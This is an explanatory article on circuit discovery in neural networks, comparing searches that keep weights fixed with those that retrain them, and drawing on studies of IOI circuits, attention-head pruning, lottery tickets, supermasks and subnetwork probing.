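# Circuit discovery in neural networks: searches that keep the weights fixed and searches that change them

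## What a circuit is, and the two ways of searching for one

Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by analysing its internal computation. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is enough to produce one behaviour when the rest are disabled. The behaviour is usually narrow, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. If a few dozen connections out of thousands are enough, a person can hope to inspect them one by one, test them in combination and work out the algorithm they implement.

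Researchers look for circuits in two ways. A frozen-weight search leaves the trained network's weights unchanged and only chooses which parts to keep. A weight-updating search also trains the network, or a small add-on to it, before or while removing parts. Weight-updating searches often find much smaller circuits, but they also change the network, so the circuit may explain the changed network rather than the original.

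### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, the embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this architecture in a form that circuit research has used ever since. The layers pass information to one another through a residual stream, which is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every layer so far. Each head or MLP reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds the result of its computation back in. The heads within a layer work independently, and their outputs add up. After the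 last layer, a final projection turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a normalising step converts these into probabilities.

Because the stream is a sum, each component's input can be split into one contribution from each earlier component. This gives a graph with an edge from each writer to every reader downstream of it. The writers are the embedding, the attention heads and the MLPs, and the readers are the inputs of later layers and the final logits. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) uses a graph of this kind for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. It has 2,041 edges, of which 870 go into the attention layers, 1,014 into the MLPs and 157 into the logits. The count depends on how finely the graph divides the model. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gets many more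 edges from the same model because it gives every head separate inputs for its query, key and value, the vectors from which a head computes which positions to attend to and what to copy from them.

A mask puts a gate z on each edge, with 1 for open and 0 for closed. The input to a reader r is then a sum over all the writers w upstream of it:

input to r = Σ [ z · a + (1 − z) · ã ]

Here a is the writer's output on the prompt and ã is a stand-in for it. An edge carries a when its gate is open and ã when its gate is closed, so with every gate open the formula gives the ordinary residual stream. Once some gates close, two readers may receive different sums and can no longer share one stream. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore store all earlier outputs and add them up separately for every reader, which takes extra memory. Masks can also be applied to whole components or single weights, in which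 case circuit size is the number of components or weights instead of edges.

### What a closed edge carries

The choice of ã determines what the circuit has to do. The usual test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task with 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects.

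The simplest stand-in for a component's activation is zero. Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and got noisy results. They argue that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. Their reference prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, and they averaged over each template separately so that each position kept its grammatical role. The average preserves the information that a position holds a name, but not which name it is or whether it appeared earlier.

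Interchange ablation takes ã from a single matched prompt instead of an average. For IOI, Senthil Kumar keeps the first clause and replaces the second "John" with a third name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing singles out "Mary". A closed edge carries its writer's output on the altered sentence, so only open edges can carry the information that John appeared twice.

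Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) disagree, and defend zero ablation as the strict test in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. They argue that activations from a similar prompt still hold traces of the original input, so a circuit that works only with those activations has not done the task in isolation. They attribute the noise that Wang and colleagues encountered to a weakness in the circuit rather than to zero ablation. The two rules seem to test different claims. Interchange ablation tests whether the circuit's edges carry whatever distinguishes the original prompt from the similar one, while the rest of the network still supplies grammar and context. Under zero ablation the circuit has to supply those as well, so it would probably be larger.

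Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, similarly conclude from experiments on published circuits that the task a circuit must perform depends partly on the ablation. They list six choices, including whether to ablate components or edges, which token positions to ablate, and what value to use. Of the seven published procedures they tabulated, no two match on all six. Circuit sizes from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model and task.

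### The published circuit for IOI

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, with all weights fixed. Their main tool, path patching, reruns the model after replacing one head's direct contribution to some later component with its value on a three-name sentence. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops sharply, that connection matters. They began at the logits and found the heads that feed them, then the heads that feed those, and so on back towards the input. They ended with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. The S in the table stands for the subject, John.

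| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Produce a similar signal by another route, through the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring that signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
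| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the ordinary name movers are ablated |

Together, the heads note the names, discard the one that repeats, and output the other. The intermediate signal mostly encodes where the repeated name appears rather than which name it is. When Wang and colleagues varied the position of the first "John" and its identity separately, position had more than twice the effect on the answer.

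Unexpectedly, ablating all three name movers at once reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, because backup heads that had been doing little took over. Wang and colleagues guess that dropout, the random disabling of units during training, had taught the model to tolerate broken parts, but they did not test this. They also left the MLPs, embeddings and normalisation steps in place throughout, so the figure of 26 counts only attention heads and is not directly comparable to the size of a circuit that also counts MLPs.

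### Measuring a circuit

Three measures of behaviour are commonly used to judge how well a circuit works. The logit difference is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, and it averages 3.56 for GPT-2 small on IOI. Task accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer scores higher than the alternatives, so it depends on which alternatives are included. Wang and colleagues compare only the two names, and the model ranks "Mary" above "John" 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports roughly 80% for the same model on IOI, probably because it uses a stricter scoring rule or different prompts. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole probability distributions over the next token. If the model's distribution is p and the circuit's is q, the divergence is the sum of p · log(p/q) over the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the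 two agree on every token.

These measures can disagree widely. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.1 in favour of "Mary" on every prompt would have perfect two-name accuracy but recover under 3% of the model's logit difference. Yu and colleagues still argue for accuracy, because outliers can distort averages of raw logits, and KL divergence over the full vocabulary penalises a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task. Accuracy is a reasonable test of whether the circuit can do the task, but it is the weakest of the three for testing whether the circuit does the task the way the model does, since very different computations can get the same prompts right.

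Wang and colleagues require a circuit to meet three criteria. F(C) denotes the average logit difference of circuit C, and F(M) that of the full model M.

**Faithfulness** is how closely a circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of a stated model, measured here by how close F(C) is to F(M). Their circuit falls 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it keeps 87% of the model's performance. The model must be stated because, when a search changes the weights, the circuit could be compared with either the original model or the changed one.

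**Completeness** means that removing any set K of the circuit's parts from both the circuit and the model leaves the two behaving similarly. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit made of only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing that sub-circuit leaves nothing in the circuit, while the model still produces the answer through the other. Checking every K is impractical for 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads showed no large discrepancy, but a greedy search for the worst case found sets with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the hardest test by the paper's own standard. Yu and colleagues use a different check that takes less computation. They delete the circuit and see whether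 what remains of the model falls to chance.

**Minimality** means that every part of the circuit contributes. For each part, there should be some set K of other parts such that, once K is removed, removing the part as well makes a clear difference. Every component of the IOI circuit meets this condition, though some change the logit difference by only about 1%. Senthil Kumar uses a stricter definition, under which a circuit is exactly minimal if no smaller subset of it is faithful. Checking this by trying every subset is feasible for 13 edges, which have 8,192 subsets, but not for 400.

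Even with the weights fixed, a circuit can match the model's behaviour while leaving out parts that the model falls back on, and scoring circuits on faithfulness alone favours such omissions. Wang and colleagues also scored a circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. It was about as faithful as the full circuit of 26, but random knockouts showed much more easily that it was incomplete.

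### Learning the gates

An automatic search over GPT-2 small's 2,041 edges has 2^2,041 possible masks to choose from. Some methods give each edge an attribution score, a quick gradient-based estimate of what closing it would do, and remove the lowest-scoring edges first. Others train the mask itself, which is difficult because a gate that jumps between 0 and 1 has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

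Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, solved this by making the gates random. The L0 norm of a list of numbers is how many of them are not zero, and they wanted to charge the network a fixed price λ for each such entry. Unlike penalties on the size of the weights, this one puts no pressure on the surviving weights to shrink. Each gate has a learnable parameter, log α. To sample the gate, one draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

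s = sigmoid( (log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β )

where β is a temperature that controls how strongly s bunches near the two ends. One then stretches s from the interval (0, 1) to a slightly wider one, say (−0.1, 1.1), and clips anything outside back to 0 or 1. The result is a hard-concrete gate. With β at 0.5 and log α at 0, it comes out as exactly 0 in about 23% of draws, exactly 1 equally often, and somewhere between in the rest. The in-between values supply a gradient and the clipped ones supply real zeros. The chance that a gate is not zero also has a simple formula, sigmoid(log α − β · log(−γ/ζ)), with γ and ζ the lower and upper ends of the stretched interval. Adding these chances up gives the expected number of open gates, which is smooth in log α. Gradient descent can then minimise the task loss plus λ times that sum.

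The straight-through estimator is a cruder method that rounds the gate to 0 or 1 on the forward pass and passes the gradient back as if no rounding had happened. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), which credits the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, calls the estimate clearly biased and says that its sign is right for a single layer of neurons but not guaranteed to be right across several. Yu and colleagues still use it to train masks on weights and edges together.

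Either technique can be used with the weights fixed or trained. Louizos and colleagues trained gates and weights together because they wanted networks that needed less computation to run. Bhaskar and colleagues put the same gates on edges and froze the weights. Their search lowers the KL divergence between model and circuit while a penalty pushes the mask towards a target sparsity. At the end, they apply a threshold to each gate to either keep or remove its edge. The optimiser is much the same in both cases, except that in the second it changes only the gates.

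### One problem, with the weights fixed or free

That makes it possible to write both searches as one problem. Let θ stand for the weights and ‖z‖₀ for the number of open gates:

minimise ‖z‖₀ subject to acc(z, θ) ≥ acc_full − ε

Here acc_full is the accuracy of the original model with every gate open, and ε is the largest drop in accuracy allowed, 0.05 in Senthil Kumar's experiments. A frozen-weight search holds θ at its original value θ₀ and chooses only z, while a weight-updating search chooses both. *Circuit Condensation* changes θ only through an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen network. It also adds a second constraint that the adapted model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, may rise by at most 5% on text outside the target task.

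The minimum number of open gates cannot be larger with free weights than with fixed weights. Let z* be the smallest mask that passes with the original weights θ₀. The pair (z*, θ₀) is also a candidate in the free problem, because a weight-updating search can leave the weights as they are. It meets the same accuracy floor, and its perplexity has not changed. The free problem therefore has a solution with ‖z*‖₀ open gates, so its minimum is at most ‖z*‖₀.

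The proof requires only that both searches share a graph, an ablation rule and a floor, so it holds for any network and behaviour. A smaller circuit after training is therefore unsurprising and is not by itself a discovery about the model. Experiments are needed to determine how much smaller the circuit is and what happened to the original computation. The proof also concerns true minima, which no practical search can be guaranteed to find on a graph of this size. A search that updates the weights may stop early and return a larger circuit than one that keeps them fixed, and Senthil Kumar reports a couple of settings where that happened.

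The problem as written also doesn't require completeness. If a model has two interchangeable sub-circuits, either one is enough to meet the floor, so any search that minimises the number of open gates will drop one of them, whether or not it changes the weights.

### A network with three edges

To see what the extra freedom allows, suppose three edges feed the output and, on a typical prompt, add 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 to the margin of the right answer over the wrong one. With all three open, the margin is 2.7. A closed edge adds 0, and the circuit must keep a margin of at least 2.4.

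Simple addition is a fair model of the last step in some real networks. In the attention-only transformers of *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), each logit is a projection of the summed embedding and head outputs, so every head adds its own share to the margin. Addition fits GPT-2 small less well, because the model normalises the residual stream before the final projection and its backup heads change their contributions when other heads are removed.

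With the weights fixed, all three edges have to stay. Removing even the weakest leaves 2.1, which is below the floor, and any other removal leaves less. If training doubles the first edge's contribution to 2.4, that edge meets the floor alone and the other two can be removed. The circuit shrinks from three edges to one, which is correct for the adapted model because one edge is enough there.

In the original network, the same edge supplied only 1.2 of the 2.7 margin and could not have met the floor by itself. A reader who took the one-edge circuit for an account of the original would miss the other two edges, which together supplied more than half the margin. Training could also have multiplied the third edge by four instead, raising its contribution from 0.6 to the same 2.4. The resulting circuit would share no edge with the first. Both circuits would have one edge and be equally sufficient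 in their own adapted models, so choosing between them would require evidence from the original network, for instance that the first edge was already the strongest there.

The search with fixed weights returned the whole network, an answer that is true of the original but explains nothing. On a real graph, the equivalent is a circuit of several hundred edges, which no one can check by hand. This is why researchers accept a change of weights.

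The two circuits differ more clearly on prompts that the original model gets wrong. Suppose that on one such prompt the first edge still adds 1.2 to the margin, but the other two subtract 0.9 and 0.6. The original model's margin is −0.3, so it answers incorrectly, as does the three-edge circuit. The one-edge circuit has a margin of 2.4 and the full adapted model has a margin of 0.9, so both answer correctly. On this prompt, the one-edge circuit therefore gives the same answer as the adapted model but not the original, which is the model we wanted to understand.

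## Pruning attention heads with and without retraining, 2019–2020

In May 2019, two research groups independently reported that a trained transformer can lose many of its attention heads and still work. One group kept training the weights while it removed heads, and the other kept the weights fixed. Both wanted to know how many heads a model needs and were not looking for circuits in today's sense. They worked mainly on machine translation, where the usual score is BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

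### Two ways to remove a head

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned an English-to-Russian transformer, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. The model has three sets of attention heads, one within the encoder, one within the decoder and one through which the decoder looks at the encoder. Each set has 48 heads, eight in each of six layers. They trained one version of the model on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, a standard translation dataset, and another on 6 million pairs of film subtitles.

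Voita and colleagues (2019) multiplied each head's output by a hard-concrete gate, which Louizos and colleagues had designed for individual weights. Starting from the fully trained model, they added a penalty on the expected number of open gates and trained the gates and weights together. A heavier penalty left fewer heads. In the main runs, they gated only the encoder's 48 heads and froze the decoder so that it could not learn to take over the functions of removed heads. The WMT model lost 0.15 BLEU with 10 encoder heads left, and the subtitle model lost 0.25 with 4 left.

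Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, ran a frozen-weight search on two finished models. The first was a larger translation transformer, from English to French, with 96 heads in each set. The second was BERT, a 2018 language model with 144 heads that users fine-tune for particular tasks. This copy did MultiNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each head h has a gate ξ, and its importance is

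I(h) = average over examples of | ∂L / ∂ξ |

where L is the loss. The absolute value stops examples on which a head helps from cancelling those on which it does harm. The group then removed heads in steps of 10%, least important first. The translation model lost about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before the scores noticeably suffered. Beyond that, they fell sharply.

Removing one head at a time had suggested that far more heads were dispensable. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference when removed individually, and for four of those eight, removal raised BLEU. A head can look dispensable because another takes over its function, as the backup name movers do in the IOI circuit, so a score that rates each head separately may not predict the effect of removing both.

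Later work supports the basic finding that some heads are redundant. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified attention model in which the number of hidden features in the data is known. Greedy pruning could remove all but about one head per feature without a significant loss.

### Why the two results are hard to compare

| | Weights trained | Weights fixed |
|---|---|---|
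| Languages | English to Russian (WMT) | English to French |
| BLEU before pruning | 29.6 | 36.05 |
| Heads in the three sets | 144 | 288 |
| Choice of heads | Learned gates | Gradient score |
| Encoder heads cut to about a fifth | Loses 0.15 BLEU | Loses about 6 BLEU |
| All three sets pruned together | 69 heads (48%) removed with no loss | About 20% removed with no noticeable loss |

The row for encoder heads is the closest match, and retraining probably explains much of the gap there between 0.15 and 6 BLEU. Nobody can work out how much from these figures, because the models differ in size, language pair and test data, and the two groups chose their heads differently. Gates that train together can account for heads that compensate for one another, which separate scores can't do. Isolating the effect of retraining would require training the same gates on the same model with its weights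 frozen, and neither paper reports such a run. Researchers still cite the two papers together, as in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025), as evidence that many heads can be removed with little loss of accuracy.

Before pruning any heads, Voita and colleagues had also identified what some of them did. Positional heads gave their highest attention to a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Other heads linked words by grammar, such as a verb and its subject, and one head in the first layer picked out the rarest words in the sentence. All of these roles were still present when 17 encoder heads were left. Because the group had identified the roles in the original model, their presence after pruning is better evidence about that model than the BLEU score is.

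With further pruning, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track grammar as well. Freezing the decoder had kept it from taking over roles from the encoder, but encoder heads could still take over roles from one another. A head that survives in the smallest adapted models may therefore have a role that it did not have in the original model.

### Train, prune, rewind, retrain

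Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked why pruned networks are so hard to train from the start if they work well once trained. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Give the network random starting weights, θ₀.
2. Train it.
3. Remove the weights of smallest magnitude, which gives a mask.
4. Rewind the surviving weights to their values in θ₀.
5. Retrain with the mask fixed.

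They usually repeated the cycle, removing perhaps 20% of the remaining weights each time. If the retrained subnetwork matches the full network's accuracy in no more training steps, it is a "winning ticket". The hypothesis is that large, randomly initialised networks contain such subnetworks.

In a 266,000-weight network that recognizes handwritten digits, a subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy stayed at or above the original level until only about 3.6% of the weights remained. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random starting weights. Those networks learned more slowly, and their accuracy was already falling when 21% of the weights remained, so the starting values mattered as well as the mask.

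A winning ticket is evidence that a subnetwork can learn a task. Rewinding discards everything the surviving weights learned in the first round of training, so the retrained subnetwork is a new model that shares a mask and a starting point with the old one but may compute its answers differently.

BERT's weights are rewound to their pretrained values rather than random ones, since the pretrained model is the useful starting point. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020), winning tickets for ten tasks had between 40% and 90% of their weights removed. On MultiNLI, a subnetwork with 70% removed scored 82.6%, against 82.4% for the full model. A mask found on BERT's pretraining task, filling in hidden words, also gave winning tickets at the same sparsity on five of the ten tasks. At least in those cases, a good mask did not have to select weights specific to the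 task.

### Retraining the parts that pruning rejected

The most direct test came from Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. They fine-tuned BERT on nine language tasks, with five random seeds per task. They then used the same importance score as Michel and colleagues to remove heads and whole MLPs as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. The remaining parts formed the "good" subnetwork. For comparison, they built two other subnetworks of the same size. One was random, and the "bad" one combined the removed parts with randomly chosen parts of the good subnetwork.

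They scored every subnetwork twice, once right after pruning and once after resetting it to the pretrained weights and fine-tuning again. The table gives both accuracies, in per cent, for MultiNLI, SST-2 (whether a film review is positive) and QNLI (whether a passage answers a question).

| Subnetwork | MultiNLI | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Good | 76, then 80 | 84, then 87 | 83, then 89 |
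| Random | 64, then 79 | 69, then 89 | 69, then 84 |
| Bad | 60, then 80 | 62, then 86 | 63, then 77 |

The good subnetwork is far ahead on all three tasks before retraining. Retraining eliminates its lead on MultiNLI and nearly eliminates it on SST-2, but the lead remains on QNLI.

One weakness is that the good and bad subnetworks overlap. Each makes up 50% to 70% of the model, and at 60%, a third of the bad subnetwork would be parts that had survived pruning. Prasanna and colleagues largely avoided this problem in a second experiment. They kept only the parts that had survived with all five seeds, about 10% to 30% of the model, and compared them with equally small subnetworks made from the parts least likely to survive. On MultiNLI, where always giving the most common answer scores 35%, the small good subnetwork scored 34% before retraining and 76% after it, while the small bad one went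 from 32% to 77%. On six of the nine tasks, the small bad and random subnetworks did nearly as well after retraining as the good one. QNLI was again an exception, with 83% for the good subnetwork and 57% for the bad.

Performance after retraining therefore does not show that the fine-tuned model had relied on the parts a search kept. On MultiNLI, none of the small subnetworks could do the task with its existing weights, but all of them learned it when retrained. The same problem affects any circuit found by a search that updates the weights, as in the three-edge example.

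The amount of damage retraining can repair depends on what the search removes. When Prasanna and colleagues removed single weights by magnitude instead of heads and MLPs, the bad subnetwork for MultiNLI recovered only to 62%, while the good one reached 84%. The bad subnetwork probably recovered less in this case because it kept mostly small weights, whereas one made of whole heads also includes their large weights.

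The rejected heads and MLPs also contained something useful from pretraining. The bad subnetworks with pretrained weights averaged 67 points over the nine tasks, while a BERT with random weights, cut to the same size and trained on the same tasks, averaged 52. Prasanna and colleagues still suspect that the tasks are easy to learn, and that pretraining helps more by making the weights easier to train than by storing specific knowledge of language. Their results are consistent with that view but don't prove it.

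The good subnetworks also changed from seed to seed. Agreement on which heads survived ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most heads had such low importance scores that removing any of them worked about equally well. But some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between models, because each seed's model was fine-tuned separately.

Heads that survived with every seed were no more likely than others to have the varied attention patterns that might carry linguistic information. The two studies classify heads differently, so this does not necessarily contradict the finding that specialised heads are pruned last. Prasanna and colleagues treat attention to a neighbouring word as trivial, and report that many important heads attend this way. Voita and colleagues would have called those heads positional and counted them as specialised.

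### Training the pruned network from scratch

If a pruned network works because of the weights it kept, the same architecture should do worse without them. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* by giving the pruned architectures random weights and training them from scratch. Most of the pruning methods they examined remove whole channels, the parallel feature maps in each layer of an image network. For these methods, the control preserves only the number of channels in each layer, not which channels the search kept.

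A fair control also needs a comparable amount of training. One pass through the data takes less computation on a small network than on a large one, so Liu and colleagues trained each pruned architecture from scratch both for as many passes as the large model had received and for roughly as much computation. The choice can change which method gives higher accuracy. With half the channels removed from a network called VGG-19, on a dataset of small images in 100 classes, fine-tuning the kept weights gave 72.3% accuracy, while training from scratch gave 71.9% with equal passes and 73.1% with equal computation. They also found that fine-tuning for four times as long barely helped.

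"Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning" (2019) reports that, with equal computation, training the pruned network from scratch matched or beat fine-tuning in nearly all tests of channel and block pruning. Fine-tuning the inherited weights worked better when the method removed individual weights and the task was large. On ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs, a ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed reached 76.1% accuracy after fine-tuning and 74.9% when trained from scratch.

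In circuit discovery, too, researchers should test how well the same procedure does without the parts a search kept, on an equal budget, before crediting the result to those parts. If a search that updates the weights gets more optimisation steps than the frozen-weight search it is compared with, the extra steps may partly explain why its circuit is smaller.

Results for attention heads differed from those for channels. Voita and colleagues trained translation models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as their pruned models. With 36 of the 144 heads, the pruned WMT model scored 29.06 BLEU and the one trained from scratch scored 28.56. The inherited weights seem to have helped, although the pruned model started from a fully trained one and so probably had more training in total. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) likewise reports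 that newer methods, especially those that adapt weights and mask together, beat random reinitialisation. The 2018 finding therefore applies to the pruning methods of that time but not to pruning in general.

It also appeared to conflict with the lottery ticket results, in which random reinitialisation had done badly. Liu and colleagues traced the conflict to the learning rate, the size of each training step. They removed 80% of the weights from a ResNet-50 and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. At a low learning rate, the network reached 90.9% accuracy from its original starting values and 89.7% from random ones. At the higher rate that researchers normally use, it reached 91.8% and 91.7%.

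Frankle and Carbin confirmed that VGG-19 can lose up to 80% of its weights and still train well from random values. They found that the starting values matter when more weights are removed. When they increased the learning rate gradually at the start of training, they found winning tickets with as many as 98.5% of the weights removed. Many papers have since supported the lottery ticket hypothesis, but *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists the lack of an agreed experimental setting as an open problem.

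## What a mask over fixed weights can learn

A search that keeps the weights fixed can still give a network abilities it never had. Masking a weight has the same effect as setting it to zero, and the search can do this to millions of weights. Keeping the weights fixed does rule out retraining, which Prasanna and colleagues found can teach a task even to parts that a search rejected, but it doesn't guarantee that the search finds only what was already there.

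### Supermasks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues came across this effect in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) while varying the steps of the lottery ticket procedure. To test whether setting removed weights to zero matters, they froze them at their random starting values instead, and the retrained networks usually did worse. Their explanation is that weights that are small after training have mostly shrunk during it, so zeroing them moves them further in the same direction. To check this, they zeroed only the removed weights that had moved towards zero and left the others at their starting values. This worked as well as the original procedure, and better when they removed many weights. They concluded that masking is a kind of training.

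A mask can also raise the accuracy of a network whose weights are never trained. A small network with random weights gets about 10% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in ten classes. With a mask that kept only the weights that had grown largest in a trained copy, the untrained network reached nearly 40%. It reached 80% when the mask kept only those large weights whose sign had not changed during training. The mask, one bit per weight, was the only information taken from the trained copy.

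Zhou and colleagues found their best masks without using a trained copy of the network. They gave each gate a learnable probability of being open and ran gradient descent on the probabilities alone. After they scaled up the remaining weights to make up for the closed gates, the masked random network scored 97.8%, compared with 97.7% for the same network with trained weights. They call a mask that lifts an untrained network above chance a supermask. On CIFAR-10, their best supermask for a network with six convolutional layers reached 76.5%, compared with 78.3% for ordinary training.

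Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that drawing gates at random made the gradient too noisy for large networks. Their algorithm, edge-popup, ranks the weights instead:

1. Give every weight w, from neuron u to neuron v, a score s.
2. On the forward pass, use only the k% of weights in each layer with the highest scores.
3. On the backward pass, apply the straight-through estimator and update every score, including those of unused weights.
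4. Repeat, without ever changing a weight.

The update is

s ← s − η · (∂L/∂I) · Z · w

where η is the learning rate, I is the total input to neuron v, and Z is the output of neuron u. The product Z · w is what the connection sends to v, or would send if it were open. If that would move v's input in the direction that lowers the loss, the score rises, and an unused connection can return to the subnetwork.

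On ImageNet, edge-popup kept 20.6 million of the 69 million random weights in a Wide ResNet-50 and reached 73.3% accuracy. A trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights scores the same, and the fully trained Wide ResNet-50 scores 78.1%. The 73.3% result used random weights that had the same magnitude within each layer and differed only in sign. Drawing the weights from a normal distribution instead reduced accuracy to 68.0%.

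Having more subnetworks to choose from also helped. When Ramanujan and colleagues widened a network but held the number of kept weights constant, accuracy rose. On CIFAR-10, the best results came from keeping between 30% and 70% of the weights, and the number of possible subnetworks is greatest at 50%. Ramanujan and colleagues give a simple argument for why more choice helps. If each subnetwork has a tiny chance q of being good and there are S of them, the chance that none is good is about (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. The formula assumes the subnetworks are independent, but they overlap, so it is better read as an intuition than a proof.

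The choice of subnetwork made little difference after training the weights in the ordinary way. The subnetwork that edge-popup found in a Wide ResNet-50 with normally distributed weights then scored 76.8%, and a random one of the same size scored 76.5%. *Slot Machines* (2021) kept every connection and searched for the best choice among several fixed random values for each one. A small network reached 97.0% on MNIST with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight.

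The random network contained the good subnetwork before anyone looked for it, but it also contained an enormous number of bad ones, and only the labelled images made it possible to tell them apart. The masked network's information about the images therefore came from those labels, through the mask.

### Masks in place of fine-tuning

Circuit researchers search trained networks, which give a mask much more useful weights to choose from than random networks do. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained masks over the fixed weights of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT for eleven tasks. Each weight has a real-valued score and a gate that is open when the score passes a threshold, and a straight-through gradient updates the scores. The new output layer for each task also keeps its random weights and gets only a mask,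 so the gates hold everything the model learns about the task.

The table gives results for four of the tasks. Named entities is the task of labelling the names of people, places and organisations. It is scored by F1, which combines the share of labelled names that are correct with the share of real names that were found. RTE is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The other figures are accuracies in per cent.

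| Task | BERT, fine-tuned | BERT, masked | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| QNLI | 91.0 | 91.3 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| Named entities | 94.6 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 93.9 |
| RTE | 69.2 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 69.2 |

RoBERTa on RTE is the one large failure. Zhao and colleagues think this may be partly because RTE has only 2,500 training examples.

The masks did not have to remove much. These runs began with 5% of the gates closed, and starting with 95% closed gave poor results because it threw away most of what pretraining had taught the model. The masks still changed what the model computes. In a plot of BERT's internal representations of film reviews, the positive and negative reviews are mixed together before masking and almost separate after it, much as they are after fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues also blended the masked and fine-tuned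 weights in varying proportions, and accuracy stayed nearly constant throughout. Switching weights off therefore seems to lead to the same region of weight space as fine-tuning them.

Such a mask therefore doesn't show where BERT had been doing sentiment analysis. Different random seeds even gave different masks with similar scores.

### Subnetwork probing

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, wanted to use masks to measure what a model already knows, so they had to check how much the mask itself was learning. The usual way to look for knowledge of grammar, for example, is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal representations as input. If the probe succeeds, the representations may contain the grammar, or the probe may have learned it from the training labels. They replaced the probe's hidden layer with a mask over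 the model, reasoning that removing parts leaves less room for learning than adding them.

They used the hard-concrete gates of Louizos and colleagues. With θ for the fixed weights, z for the gates and L for the loss on an input x with label y, the search solves

minimise average of L( f(x; θ · z), y ) + λ · (expected share of open gates)

The average is over the training examples and the random draws of the gates. The penalty weight λ stays at zero for the first quarter of training, rises steadily over the next half, and then stays constant. By default, each gate controls all the incoming weights of one neuron. An output layer, which turns the encoder's final representations into labels, trains along with the mask.

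Cao and colleagues tested BERT on tagging parts of speech, parsing (finding which word each word depends on, and how) and recognizing named entities. They compared the mask with a probe with one hidden layer and with fine-tuning the whole model. They repeated the tests on two controls. In one, they reset the encoder's layers to random values but kept the word embeddings, and in the other they reset both. The reset layers contain nothing learned in pretraining, so a method's accuracy on the controls cannot come from knowledge it found in those layers.

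| Task and method | Pretrained | Random encoder | Random encoder and embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech, probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parts of speech, fine-tuning | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
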